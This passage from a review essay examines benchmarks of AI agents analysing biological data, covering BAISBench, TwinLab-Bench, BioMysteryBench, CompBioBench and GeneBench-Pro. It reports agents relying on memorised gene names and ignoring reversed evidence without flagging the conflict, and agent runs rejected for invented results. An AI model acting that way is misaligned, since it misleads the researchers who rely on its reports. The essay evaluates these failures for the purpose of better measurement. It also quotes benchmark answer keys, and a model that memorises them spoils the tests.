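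The experiment is a weak test of whether Opus 5 can reason from evidence, because the dossier contained so little of it. A simple statistical model trained on the genetic measurements scored 49.5% on these pairs, slightly less than it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. When Brilli and Georgila added an artificial line that was right 95% of the time, Opus 5 followed it and scored 96.2%. They also warn that removing a dossier changes the length and layout of the prompt as well as its content, a caution that applies to any no-data baseline.

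Their tests on published benchmarks are more informative about when names matter. For 96 questions from LitQA2, the literature section of LAB-Bench, they supplied the passage containing the answer and then removed more and more of its words:

| Words removed | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 53.1% | 39.6% |

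Names made no difference when the passage was complete, but added 13.5 points when it was removed. On another set of tasks, where the prompt was mainly a name and a list of candidate genes, hiding the names cut accuracy from 74.2% to 8.2%, about chance. A model relies less on names when the prompt contains enough evidence to answer the question. But an agent has to analyze a dataset to get the kind of answer that a passage states in words.

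### Famous studies and new ones

If models remember published results, they should do best on the studies that people discuss most. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found such a pattern. The benchmark has 1,920 entries from CRISPR screens, experiments in which researchers disrupt or alter the activity of thousands of genes to see which affect a trait such as drug resistance. The model reads a description of the screen and ranks the 100 genes it thinks most likely to have had an effect. It never receives the measurements, so its score is in effect a no-data baseline.

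Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on screens from papers with more citations. It also scored higher on older screens, but citations largely explained this difference. One plausible reason is that the model memorized results from much-cited papers. Another is that much-cited screens may deal with well-understood biology, which would help even a model that had never seen the results.

Gemini 3 Pro's lower score on newer screens is not clear evidence of memorisation. It scored 0.111 on 19 entries published after September 2025, compared with 0.157 on the main test set (0 is random and 1 is a perfect ranking). De Brouwer and colleagues also tested a crude method that lists the genes that most often had an effect in similar screens from before 2021. This method uses no data from later papers, yet its score fell by a third, from 0.133 to 0.089, which is a slightly larger drop in proportion than Gemini's.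 Most of the new screens measure molecular activity inside the cell, compared with only about an eighth of the main test set, so the type of screen could account for the fall.

### What agents do when the data change

To test whether individual answers depended on the data, Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the files for each of their 18 questions. In the first, they shuffled the cells and genes without affecting the answer. In the second, they removed the evidence for the answer, and in the third, they reversed the evidence so that it favoured another option. For the question about which gene identifies blood-vessel cells, they reversed the evidence by swapping the values of *PECAM1* and the muscle stem-cell gene *PAX7* in every cell. They recomputed a statistic on each file to confirm that the edit had worked.

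Evidence-grounded accuracy counts a correct answer only if the agent also passes two tests. When the evidence is missing, the agent must change its answer or say that the data can't settle the question. When the evidence is reversed, it must switch to the option the data now support. The three Claude models averaged 41% on this measure, compared with 95% on ordinary accuracy.

The most accurate models were not the most responsive to the data. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 31%. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 87% of the original questions correctly and had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 56%. Haiku also did worst without data, so it may have relied more on the files because it knew less. But part of its lead came from changing its answer without saying that evidence was missing. When Zhang and Li required an explicit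 statement that evidence was missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

Agents might ignore reversed evidence because they can't analyse it or because their prior knowledge overrides it. To find out which, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten questions and their datasets. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but recognisable gene names had often kept them from acting on the results.

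BAISBench's scoring hides this problem because the answer key stays the same when the data change. An agent therefore gets full marks for ignoring the reversed evidence and no points for following it. Language models used as judges made the same mistake when they had the original key, but they did considerably better when told to grade whether the answer followed from the evidence.

### Experiments in TwinLab-Bench

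If an agent has to request the decisive measurements, it can't just read them from a file. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) has 52 tasks built on this principle, nearly all from the records of real laboratories in the physical sciences, life sciences and engineering. Wan and Zhu cut each record off at some point in the work and give the agent the notebooks, raw data and provisional conclusions up to then. In most tasks, the agent can then design experiments within a budget. In one task, the laboratory had eventually found that a protein reading came from soap in a solution, not from the cells.

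The agent describes each experiment in ordinary language. A second AI agent, the laboratory's "twin", looks up the recorded result. If the laboratory never ran that experiment, the twin calculates a result with programs that Wan and Zhu wrote for the task, mostly from the laboratory's own measurements. A third agent compares the final report with what the laboratory later found.

The twin is much more reliable than a language model that makes up plausible readings. Wan and Zhu replayed requests that real laboratories had made. A model given only the task description deviated from the record on 41% of them, and the twin on 2%. In a separate check on three tasks, they hid some recorded conditions and rebuilt the programs without them. For hidden conditions outside the range of the remaining data, the median error was 2.47%. Predictions for conditions far from anything the laboratory tried could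 be worse.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. A report that misses any core point gets zero for the whole task. The tasks are still solvable, since replaying the experts' experiments in the twin earned an average of 97.8.

Opus 5.5 scored zero in 16 runs on tasks that required experiments, and Wan and Zhu attribute 12 of these failures to poor experimental decisions. Most often, the model accepted an explanation without running a test that could have ruled it out. In one task, a sugar measurement in oysters came out about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 ruled out the pipettes as the cause after checking them with water, but it never tested the one-microlitre transfer that delivered only about 70% of the sample.

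Wan and Zhu checked in several ways whether the model was relying on memory. In a session without tools, Opus 5.5 could name the source of nine tasks but couldn't recall the conclusion of any. It scored 43.3 on those nine tasks and 43.2 on the 22 whose sources it didn't recognise, so recognition doesn't seem to have helped.

They also set the budget to zero on 33 tasks whose starting files lacked the decisive data. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash passed none of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rubric also requires agents to support their conclusions with evidence from the run, so an agent that remembered the right answer could still fail.

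Changing the hidden state of the laboratory is a better test. Wan and Zhu left the task description and starting files unchanged but replaced the true cause of the problem with another one documented in the literature. The twin then returned readings that fitted the new cause, so an agent that repeated the published conclusion would be wrong. They prepared 11 such cases. In one, Opus 5.5 never ran an experiment that the change affected. In eight of the other ten, its conclusion followed the new state. In one it got only the direction right, and in the last its conclusion was consistent with the new state but unverified.

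With ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the result doesn't clearly differ from the 61% of runs in which Zhang and Li's Claude models followed reversed evidence. If the difference is real, one reason may be plausibility, since Wan and Zhu used causes that scientists had documented, while putting *PAX7* in blood-vessel cells contradicts the textbooks. Plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Li's agents followed ordinary-looking reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, in only 67% of runs.

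### When prior knowledge is legitimate

Scientists also use what they already know. A biologist who found *PAX7* active in blood-vessel cells, and *PECAM1* in muscle stem cells, would suspect that someone had mixed up the labels. Keeping *PECAM1* as the answer could then be good judgement, as long as the biologist reported the conflict. In Zhang and Li's experiment, most of the runs that kept the original answer didn't mention a conflict.

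The wording of that question also partly excuses the agents. Which marker "was used to identify" the cells depends on what the original researchers did, and editing the file doesn't change that. *PECAM1* is therefore arguably the right answer to the question as worded, even though it is wrong for the edited data.

Bayes' rule gives a more general account of how knowledge and data should combine:

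odds after seeing the data = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the data are under one answer than under the other. Suppose known biology makes answer A nine times as likely as answer B, but the data are 20 times as probable if B is right. The odds are then 20 to 9 in favour of B, so the agent should switch to B. If the data are only three times as probable under B, A remains ahead by 3 to 1, but the agent's confidence in A should fall from 90% to 75%. An agent may therefore keep its answer when the data are weak, but strong enough data should change it.

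Zhang and Li's agents did lose some confidence. The Claude models' average confidence fell from 90 out of 100 on the original data to 77 on the reversed data. A score based only on the chosen option doesn't measure this drop.

The rule also assumes prior knowledge is independent of the dataset. If an agent favours A because it has read the paper that first analysed these measurements, it counts the same evidence twice. Murphy and colleagues avoided this by citing separate genetic studies, but an agent would make this mistake if it expected neuron genes because it remembered the original Alzheimer's paper.

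Researchers can legitimately use prior knowledge to choose an analysis, spot an implausible result and interpret what the data show, if that knowledge comes from independent evidence, but it can't replace the analysis when the question is what a particular dataset shows. The *FOXL1* question requires both outside knowledge and a look at the data.

### Choosing a remedy

The easiest remedy is to filter out questions that models can answer without the data. Nie and colleagues gave each task to five leading models without the files and discarded it if at least three answered correctly. On QRData, this lowered the scores of all the models they tested, by up to about 21%. But if five models guess independently on a four-option question that does need the data, at least three will be right about 10% of the time, and the filter will discard a good question. If each model instead has a 40% chance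 of remembering the answer, the filter will keep the question about two times in three. The filter also goes out of date as newer models learn more.

Filtering tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because knowledgeable models give the right answer and the filter counts it as wrong. At least four BAISBench questions have keys that the data don't support. Filtering also removes questions about findings that agree with established biology, even though real analyses often produce such findings.

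Hiding names worked well for Zhang and Li's marker-gene questions, but it removes information that analysts legitimately need. An agent can't calculate the share of mitochondrial reads if it doesn't know which genes are mitochondrial, and it can't name a cell type from coded markers. Replacing a gene's name with a description may not hide which gene it is. When Brilli and Georgila described what each gene does, a model recovered the exact gene in 114 of 120 attempts, compared with 2 of 72 when it saw only codes.

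Benchmark makers can also keep their questions private. *OmicsBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 97 bioinformatics tasks, 94 of them private. This keeps the questions out of training data, but the answers come from published papers that may be in it. Using only recent papers helps for a while, but newer models may already have been trained on the 2024 and 2025 papers that Panigrahi and colleagues chose. De Brouwer and colleagues plan to add new screens every quarter, which should help for longer if they keep doing it.

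Using unpublished results reduces the risk of contamination, but a model may still answer from prior knowledge. A new lung dataset will mostly contain familiar cell types with familiar markers, so a model may predict many of its findings correctly without seeing the data. A benchmark built entirely on unpublished data therefore still needs a no-data baseline.

Altering the data is the most direct way to test whether an answer depends on them, but it also takes the most work. Zhang and Li built and checked every version by hand. During development, one agent detected a swap by reading a file name left in a compressed file's header, so they had to rewrite all the files, including the originals, in the same way. Each altered version also needs a new answer key. Simulated data make this easier, because the benchmark's makers choose the true values.

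A no-data baseline takes little more than another run of the benchmark, so there is no good reason to publish a data-grounded score without one. Making altered versions is probably worth the effort for a sample of the tasks, especially those that models often answer correctly without the files.

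## Fixing the right answer when several analyses are defensible

Even when a question can't be answered without the data, two careful analysts may answer it differently. The benchmark's makers then have to decide which answer to mark as correct. Studies in which many teams analyse the same dataset suggest that this decision is often arbitrary.

### How far careful analysts disagree

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, or slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, or nearly three times the odds. Twenty teams found significantly higher odds for dark-skinned players and nine found no significant difference. The teams chose which other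 variables to adjust for, and their 29 analyses used 21 different combinations.

Brain scans need even more processing before anyone can test a hypothesis. In a study that Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published in 2020, 70 teams tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about which brain regions become active when people make decisions about gambles. The scans came from 108 people, according to *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, the paper that released them. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, gives the share of teams that said yes to each hypothesis. The teams largely agreed on some hypotheses, with 84.3% saying yes to one and only 5.7% to some others. But on five hypotheses, between 22% and 37% said yes. When 32.9% of teams say yes, two teams picked at random agree only 56% of the time (0.329² + 0.671²), slightly more than the 50% expected if each team had tossed a coin.

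The commentary attributes some of this disagreement to the yes-or-no format. Two teams with similar results can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and so can two agents when a benchmark marks every answer right or wrong.

Evidence suggests that the disagreement does not come from a lack of skill, so a benchmark cannot resolve it by using the best experts' answers. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams estimated how immigration affects public support for social policy. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their prior views explained the differences.

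Analysts do agree on some questions. For *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 individuals and teams analysed recordings of brain activity made with infrared light. At least 80% of these analysts reached the same verdict on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group. But most analysts rejected some hypotheses that the organisers expected to be true, so it would be risky to use the majority verdict as the answer key.

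### AI analysts disagree too

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) argues that many empirical questions have no single best analysis, so training AI agents to give the best response may not make them agree more often.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents analyse three datasets, including the football records. They specified in advance which quantity the agents should estimate, so the results couldn't differ merely because the agents had measured different things. Another model audited all 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them, for reasons such as invented results. The estimates from the 3,303 runs that passed still differed. On a question about television news and political views, they ranged from negative to positive.

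The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Bertran and colleagues strongly encouraged agents to find supporting evidence, the agents endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. The audit narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a larger effect, with agents assigned opposing beliefs often reaching opposing conclusions.

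Results vary even without such steering. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that outputs differed between runs with identical settings, though the models in that test couldn't revise their code after writing it.

When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the documented method of one of the human teams that had analysed the football data, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. A benchmark could prescribe every step in the same way, but it would then no longer test whether an agent can choose an analysis.

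### How defensible choices add up over a long task

Let *p* be the chance that, at a given step, a faultless analyst makes a defensible choice that leads to an answer the key counts as wrong. If 30% of good analysts would choose a different cutoff from the key's writer, and a third of those cutoffs change the final answer, *p* is 10%. The earlier calculation for six decisions then extends to any number of steps *k*:

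pass rate of a faultless analyst = (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The table shows this pass rate for 3, 6 and 13 steps, which are the smallest, median and largest numbers of major decisions in a GeneBench-Pro problem.

| Chance *p* at each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 51% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 25% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% | 5% |

The formula assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, an analyst who trained in the same laboratory as the key's writer may agree with the writer at every step, while an outsider may disagree at several. Such correlation between steps raises the average pass rate. With *p* at 10% and six steps, the rate would be 53% if the steps were independent and 90% if each analyst either matched the key at every step or differed at every step, so the actual rate probably lies between the two.

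Even a moderate loss makes scores hard to interpret. If the ceiling is 53%, an agent that scores 40% seems to fail most tasks but has done a sound analysis on about three-quarters of them. Agents also become harder to compare. Suppose two agents never make a mistake, but one shares more of the key writer's habits, so *p* is 5% for that agent and 15% for the other. On six-step tasks, they would score 74% and 38%.

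Accepting every defensible answer can make a question almost impossible to fail. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, it would mean accepting any odds ratio from 0.89 to 2.93. Listing the defensible choices instead is also difficult. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues drew up such a list, and about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered from the agents' analyses weren't on it. At least one unlisted choice changed a conclusion.

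BAISBench and HeurekaBench use published conclusions as their answer key, so their answers depend on the choices the original analysts made. Other benchmarks are designed to bring *p* close to zero, either by asking only about independently established facts or by simulating the data.

### Asking for a known fact about the sample

Anthropic illustrates the problem with metformin, a diabetes drug that works for some patients and not for others. A 2011 paper reported that a genetic variant predicted patients' response to the drug, and the finding held in two groups of patients. In 2012, a study of people with pre-diabetes found no such effect, and an analysis of five groups then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. Someone writing a benchmark question about this variant would have to pick one of these results.

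For BioMysteryBench, Anthropic told its question writers to ask about properties of the data that don't depend on anyone's interpretation, such as which organ the cells came from, which virus had infected a patient, or which gene the researchers had switched off. The researchers knew which gene they had targeted, and a separate laboratory test had identified the virus. The agent can install software, use public biological databases and choose any method, because only its final answer counts.

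Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), an independent leaderboard, describes one of the harder tasks, in which the agent receives raw sequencing files for twelve samples and has to name two genes that researchers suppressed. They suppressed one gene in four samples and the other in another four, and the last four were controls. The agent can estimate how active every gene is in every sample, look for genes that are unusually inactive in the right four samples, and check the candidates against the original reads. Muse Spark settled on a weak signal and named the wrong genes. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of time. Claude Opus 5 adapted the work to the four available processor cores, checked the reads and got the right answer. The experiment fixes the correct answer whichever analysis an agent chooses, though reaching it depends partly on how well the agent manages computing time.

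At least one expert solved 76 of the 99 questions BioMysteryBench started with, and the panel solved none of the other 23. People may still be able to solve those. If one in five qualified experts could solve a question, a panel of five would miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

A question that nobody solves might be faulty, or its data might not contain the answer. Anthropic therefore required each writer to submit a validation notebook, a worked analysis showing that the data contain the answer. This check is useful, but the writer knew the answer in advance. With some 20,000 genes to look through, a person who expects liver cells can probably find a few genes that fit. A stricter check would give a second analyst the right answer alongside several plausible wrong ones and see whether the data favour the right one.

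Anthropic's later changes suggest that the notebooks didn't expose every faulty question. Anthropic had already dropped four broken questions before publication. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, it reports removing another nine after outside feedback, three from the solvable set (4%) and six from the hard set (26%). Faulty questions tend to end up in the hard set because it consists of the questions that no expert solved.

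Removing questions also makes it harder to compare scores over time. Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of the original hard set, and Opus 5 solved 49.4% of the reduced one. If Mythos Preview had failed all six of the removed questions, its score on the remaining 17 would be about 41%, so more than half of the apparent improvement could come from the removals. They matter much less on the solvable set, where Opus 5 scored 90.1%.

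### How often the agents repeat a success

Anthropic ran every question five times and had Claude Mythos Preview analyse the results. Of the problems in the solvable set that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in at least four of the five attempts. On the hard set, this share was 44%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 75% on the solvable set to 22% on the hard set. Mythos Preview reached 94% on the solvable set, but its successes were also less repeatable on the hard set.

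The percentages for the hard set come from very few problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 27 of 115 attempts (23.5%), and its figures are consistent with nine solved problems, four of them solved reliably. If it had solved one more of those nine reliably, the 44% would have been 56%. The contrast with the solvable set is still probably real, since it appears in both models' results.

A single success can also be a guess. An agent with a 10% chance of guessing the right organ will get it at least once in five attempts 41% of the time. Known facts are easy to grade, but some are also easy to guess, so repeated attempts are more important here than on a task that requires a precise number. However, Anthropic found that when Opus 4.6 was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they converged on, which is a good habit in an analyst.

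Vals AI's results suggest that current models commit to answers more readily than they should. Failed attempts usually ended in a confident wrong answer, although OpenAI's models expressed uncertainty more often than the others. Another model assessed this from the agents' final messages alone, so it may have missed doubts expressed earlier.

In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the Vals AI table with 81.1% across both sets, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6%. Opus 5 scored 79.3%, while Anthropic's two reported scores for it combine to about 82%. Given the different tools and time limits in the two evaluations, the results are close enough to make Anthropic's figures credible.

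### CompBioBench and altered records

Genentech and Roche independently arrived at a similar design. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* introduced their 100-task benchmark, CompBioBench. Its makers delete or scramble the labels in real datasets, or add synthetic data, and the agent has to work out what they removed or changed.

If a benchmark's makers delete a label, an agent with internet access might recognise the dataset and look up the original, if it is still in a public database. Scrambling has an advantage here because no public record shows which two samples had their labels swapped, although an agent that finds the original could still compare the files. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* warns of a newer risk, that solutions other people post online may interfere with later runs.

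GPT-5.4 scored 83%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 82% and Claude Opus 4.6 81%, each in its developer's own coding agent. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 points, so these differences are too small to rank the three. On the hardest questions, Opus 4.6 scored 69%, GPT-5.4 59% and Gemini 49%. The agents started on an almost empty computer and had to fetch the software and reference data themselves, so the scores also reflect practical skills that a benchmark with everything installed wouldn't test.

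### Simulating the data

Known facts can settle only questions that someone has already answered. OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro avoids this limit by using simulated data. Its makers know every cause in the data because they wrote the program that generated it. The problems can therefore ask for quantities that no real dataset could confirm, such as the true effect of a drug in patients with a certain gene.

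In *GeneBench*, Li and Ho (2026) count a choice as a decision point only if a careful analyst can settle it from the supplied evidence and a plausible wrong choice would substantially change the analysis or the answer. Opening files and fine-tuning a setting don't count. They built GeneBench-Pro from an earlier version with 103 problems, dropping three, redesigning 54 and adding 29, for a total of 129. Each problem has 3 to 13 decision points, with a median of six.

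Most of their design rules are ways of keeping *p* close to zero while leaving *k* large:

- The answer key contains what a correct analysis of the supplied data would give, even if it differs from the number in the simulation. If a program tosses a fair virtual coin 100 times and gets 56 heads, the best estimate from the data is 0.56, and an agent that reports it shouldn't fail because the program used 0.50.
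- When several methods look reasonable, something in the data or the prompt must rule out all but one. The remaining method must also be well supported in the literature.
- Reasonable cutoffs must all lead to an accepted answer. The agent has to notice that some samples are bad, but it needn't guess whether the key's writer removed those above 10% or above 12%.
- Plausible mistakes must lead to clearly different answers. Li and Ho test this by repeating the analysis with one decision made wrongly and checking that the result falls outside the accepted range.
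- The prompt states which quantity to estimate but not how.

Li and Ho also check where agents fail. If every agent fails at the same point, the problem has one hard step rather than six.

These rules are sensible but hard to follow, as the outside reviews showed. Eleven experts examined 84 problems, and Li and Ho withdrew two because of fatal faults. One reviewer complained that a graded solution rested on "a particular pipeline not uniquely dictated by the prompt". Another found that the reference solution didn't properly implement the standard method it was supposed to use, so an agent that applied the method correctly could have failed. Li and Ho repaired such problems, which their own checks had missed.

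The other 47 problems had no outside review. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.1% of attempts on these and 25.7% on the reviewed ones. Wrong answer keys should lower scores, so this is mildly reassuring about the unreviewed keys. But Li and Ho didn't choose the reviewed problems at random, and they also asked the reviewers how to make those problems harder.

The reviewers saw the intended solution. Someone who finds a worked solution reasonable may not have thought of it alone, and might have found a different one just as reasonable. To test directly whether *p* is small, one could give several experts the prompt and data without the solution and count how many match the key. At 10 to 40 hours per problem, this would take considerable expert time, but we could learn a lot from a sample of ten problems. Li and Ho report no human pass rate. BioMysteryBench, despite its faulty questions, did test its problems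 on people who didn't know the answers.

### The carrier-screening problem

One GeneBench-Pro problem concerns an inherited disease linked to an invented gene, *DRX1*. A carrier has one faulty copy of the gene and is healthy. If both parents are carriers, each child has a one-in-four chance of the disease. The agent has to estimate the probability that a person of African ancestry is a carrier despite a negative test, and the probability that this person and a partner from a given list would conceive an affected child.

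The agent receives five tables, which cover the adults who took the test, the possible partners, control samples with known carrier status, the parts of the gene the test examines, and the raw test measurements.

The agent must first decide which measurements indicate a carrier. One type of faulty copy is missing a section of the gene, which the test detects as a drop in the amount of DNA. The agent has to exclude any misleading signal from similar stretches of DNA elsewhere in the genome. Some people have two markers of a fault. The agent should count these once if they are on the same copy of the gene, because they represent one inherited fault, and separately if they are on opposite copies.

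Next, the agent uses the control samples to work out how often the test misses a carrier. The test is poor at detecting the missing section in people of African ancestry, and an agent that pools all the controls won't see this. With a carrier frequency *c*, a detection rate *s* and no false positives, Bayes' rule gives the remaining risk after a negative test:

remaining risk = *c*(1 − *s*) / (*c*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *c*)

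Suppose 10% of people are carriers, half of the carriers have the missing section, and the test detects 60% of those carriers and 95% of the other carriers. The average detection rate is 77.5%, so someone who tests negative still has a 2.4% chance of being a carrier. An agent that used a pooled rate of 90% would get 1.1%, less than half the true risk. The real problem is harder because the test also gives false positives, and its error rates vary between batches.

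In the last stage, the agent estimates the share of partners who are carriers. Only some partners have test results, and those partners are not typical of the full list, so the agent has to adjust for this. It can then multiply the person's remaining risk by that share and by one quarter.

The correct remaining risk is 0.0396 and the correct risk for the couple is 0.00277, which implies that about 28% of the partners are carriers. An agent whose only mistake was to use just the tested partners would get the remaining risk right but the couple's risk wrong. It would fail, because every graded number has to be within the accepted range.

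### Results on GeneBench-Pro

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7%, the best result for a standard model when OpenAI released the benchmark in June 2026, but its success rate varied widely between problems. It usually had ten attempts at each problem. It failed every attempt on 45.7% of the problems and solved 30.2% of them at least half the time. GPT-5.2 had failed every attempt on 77.5%, so the newer model can solve many problems that the older one never did.

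More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 3.7% with reasoning switched off to 14.4% at the low setting and 22.5% at medium. Going from medium to the maximum added only another 6 points. A separate "Pro" version reached 31.5%.

The attrition formula also gives a rough estimate of how reliable the agents are at each step. If every problem had six equally hard and independent decisions, a pass rate of 28.7% would mean getting 81% of them right, and GPT-5.5's 12.0% would mean 70%. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore more than double the score. To pass 90% of such problems, an agent would need to get more than 98% of its decisions right. Agents always fail some problems and usually pass others, so the decisions are clearly not equally hard, and these figures are only averages for an imaginary typical problem.

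OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) predicted that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. That would be a steep rise from 28.7%, but GPT-5 scored below 5% when work on the first version began, and under the formula, scores can climb quickly once individual decisions become reliable.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Li and Ho attribute many failures to agents that notice a problem but don't change their method, as GPT-5.5 did with the six protein fragments. Their example of a drug whose effect depends on a patient's genes shows why acting on a clue can be much harder than spotting it.

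In this problem, patients start treatment at different times, and the decision to start is linked to a biomarker, a measurement that tracks their health. The drug then changes the biomarker. If an analyst ignores the biomarker, the drug may look harmful because sicker patients are more likely to get it. If the analyst adjusts for the biomarker in the usual way, the estimate leaves out part of the drug's benefit, because the drug works partly by improving the biomarker.

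GPT-5.5 used a standard survival model that accounted for patients starting treatment at different times, but not for the feedback between drug and biomarker. GPT-5.6 Sol removed 818 patients who were already on the drug when the study began. It then estimated how likely each patient was to start treatment at each point, given the biomarker, and gave more weight to patients whose treatment was unexpected. In the weighted data, treatment no longer depends on the biomarker, so the analyst can compare treated and untreated patients without adjusting for it again.

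In this example, "acting" means recognising that a timing problem requires a different class of model, which an agent can't do if it doesn't know that class.

One of the reviewers, Lex Flagel, who directs data science at the agricultural genomics company Gencove, thought instead that most agents failed on discrepancies in the data, such as swapped ancestry labels, and were not cautious enough about them. This could mean they missed the discrepancies altogether, whereas Li and Ho believe models consistently notice such problems. Scoring each decision separately would help show whether they do. Li and Ho are considering this for a future version, but they want to keep the final answer as the main measure because a laboratory can't use an analysis that goes wrong at the last step.

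### Identifying a sample is not explaining it

Asking for known facts removes the arbitrary answer keys by avoiding the questions on which competent analysts disagree. Researchers usually know which organ their cells came from and want to know what the cells do, or why they differ between patients. BioMysteryBench has few questions of this kind because the answers are rarely established facts. In the Alzheimer's study, a benchmark question could cover which of the 48 people had signs of the disease, but not whether the disease mainly affects neurons or microglia, which is where the two analyses differ.

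An agent can also identify a sample without a sound analysis. To find a gene that researchers have switched off, it may only need to look for the one whose activity has fallen most. It could wrongly treat every cell as an independent observation and still name the right gene, because the effect is so large. The same mistake would ruin a study of subtle differences between patients and controls.

Identification is useful when laboratories mix up samples or hospitals need to know which virus a patient has. The tasks also require agents to search large, messy files for a signal that nobody has pointed out, which written questions can't test. A high score on BioMysteryBench is good evidence of that ability, but weaker evidence that an agent can explain what it finds.

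### Simulated data contain what their makers put in

GeneBench-Pro can test for statistical mistakes that BioMysteryBench does not catch, but Li and Ho acknowledge that its simulated data are smaller in scale and better documented than data from real studies, and lack their peculiar faults. The benchmark's makers also planted the important anomalies, whereas most oddities in a real dataset have no effect on the conclusion, and an experienced analyst learns which ones to ignore. An agent that treated every oddity as a clue might do well on simulated problems but waste a lot of time in a laboratory.

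The prompts seem designed to prevent agents from thinking this way. They falsely state that the data "came from a real experiment" and that the quality of the agent's reasoning will affect its grade. The data are simulated, and the grading program checks only the final answers. An agent that recognises the style of a benchmark may not believe either statement.

A simulation can also get the biology wrong. One reviewer found that a faulty formula had made the correlation between parents' and children's genetic scores too low, at 0.38. Li and Ho corrected the error, but the accuracy of the answer key still depends on how well its makers understand the biology. No agent can discover anything in these data that would surprise those makers. Anthropic has a related worry about SciGym, a simulated biology laboratory, because it is unclear how closely success there corresponds to performance on real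 data.

CompBioBench suggests adding a known change to a real dataset as a compromise, so that the background noise is real and the answer is still certain. This works for problems such as swapped labels or an artificial batch effect, but it is harder for a chain of six decisions, because the real data may already contain an effect that interferes with the added one.

### Problems hardened against particular models

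OpenAI used its own GPT models to test the GeneBench-Pro problems and make them harder. Revising problems until GPT models fail should make the benchmark unfairly hard for those models. OpenAI suspected this bias but pointed out that competitors' models at best matched the GPT model of the same period and mostly did much worse.

A rough comparison of the two versions shows no sign that the hardening hurt GPT models more. GPT-5.5 fell from 25.0% on GeneBench to 12.0% on GeneBench-Pro, losing about half of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 11.2% to 3.1%, losing nearly three-quarters. The two versions may have used different settings for Gemini.

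The bias could also favour GPT models. AI systems helped to design and review the problems, and Bertran and colleagues found that different models systematically prefer different analyses. If a GPT model helped to judge which analysis was defensible, other GPT models might be more likely to choose it. Agents that share the habits of whoever wrote the answer key can score far higher than equally sound agents that don't, as in the example with 74% and 38%. Human reviewers reduce this risk but can't remove it, and they didn't see 47 of the problems.

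Model rankings differ between benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were level on CompBioBench, which neither OpenAI nor Google made, but on OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, GPT-5.4 scored 8.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also far ahead of Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model tested on GeneBench-Pro. On Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, however, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 79.3% to 71.1% in Vals AI's tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each led on their own company's benchmark. This could be a coincidence, or each company may train its models for the skills it considers important and then build a benchmark around the same skills. Independent testing of the 50 problems that OpenAI gave to Artificial Analysis can't rule out either explanation, because OpenAI also wrote those problems and their answer keys.

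## What makes a data task realistic

OpenAI used simulated data in GeneBench-Pro, and Anthropic asked about known facts in BioMysteryBench, so that they could be sure of the correct answers. Both choices make a task less realistic than ordinary research, but in such different ways that the word "realistic" is too vague for comparing them. A benchmark's makers can decide separately how raw and how large the data are, whether to include failed and conflicting experiments, how much the prompt prescribes, which tools and sources the agent may use, and how long it may work. In BixBench3, for instance, the agent starts from the original sequencing files of a real study, but the prompt names the programs to run on them.

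### Starting from the sequencer's files

Edison Scientific released BixBench3 in August 2026 to measure whether agents can do the computing for an entire study. Each of its 20 tasks comes from a published paper. The agent receives the study's raw data, a research objective and instructions about methods, and must produce 4 to 14 result files. A program compares these with the files the original researchers published. Sixteen tasks involve measurements of gene activity, and six combine several kinds of data. BAISBench starts from a finished table of cells and genes instead of raw data.

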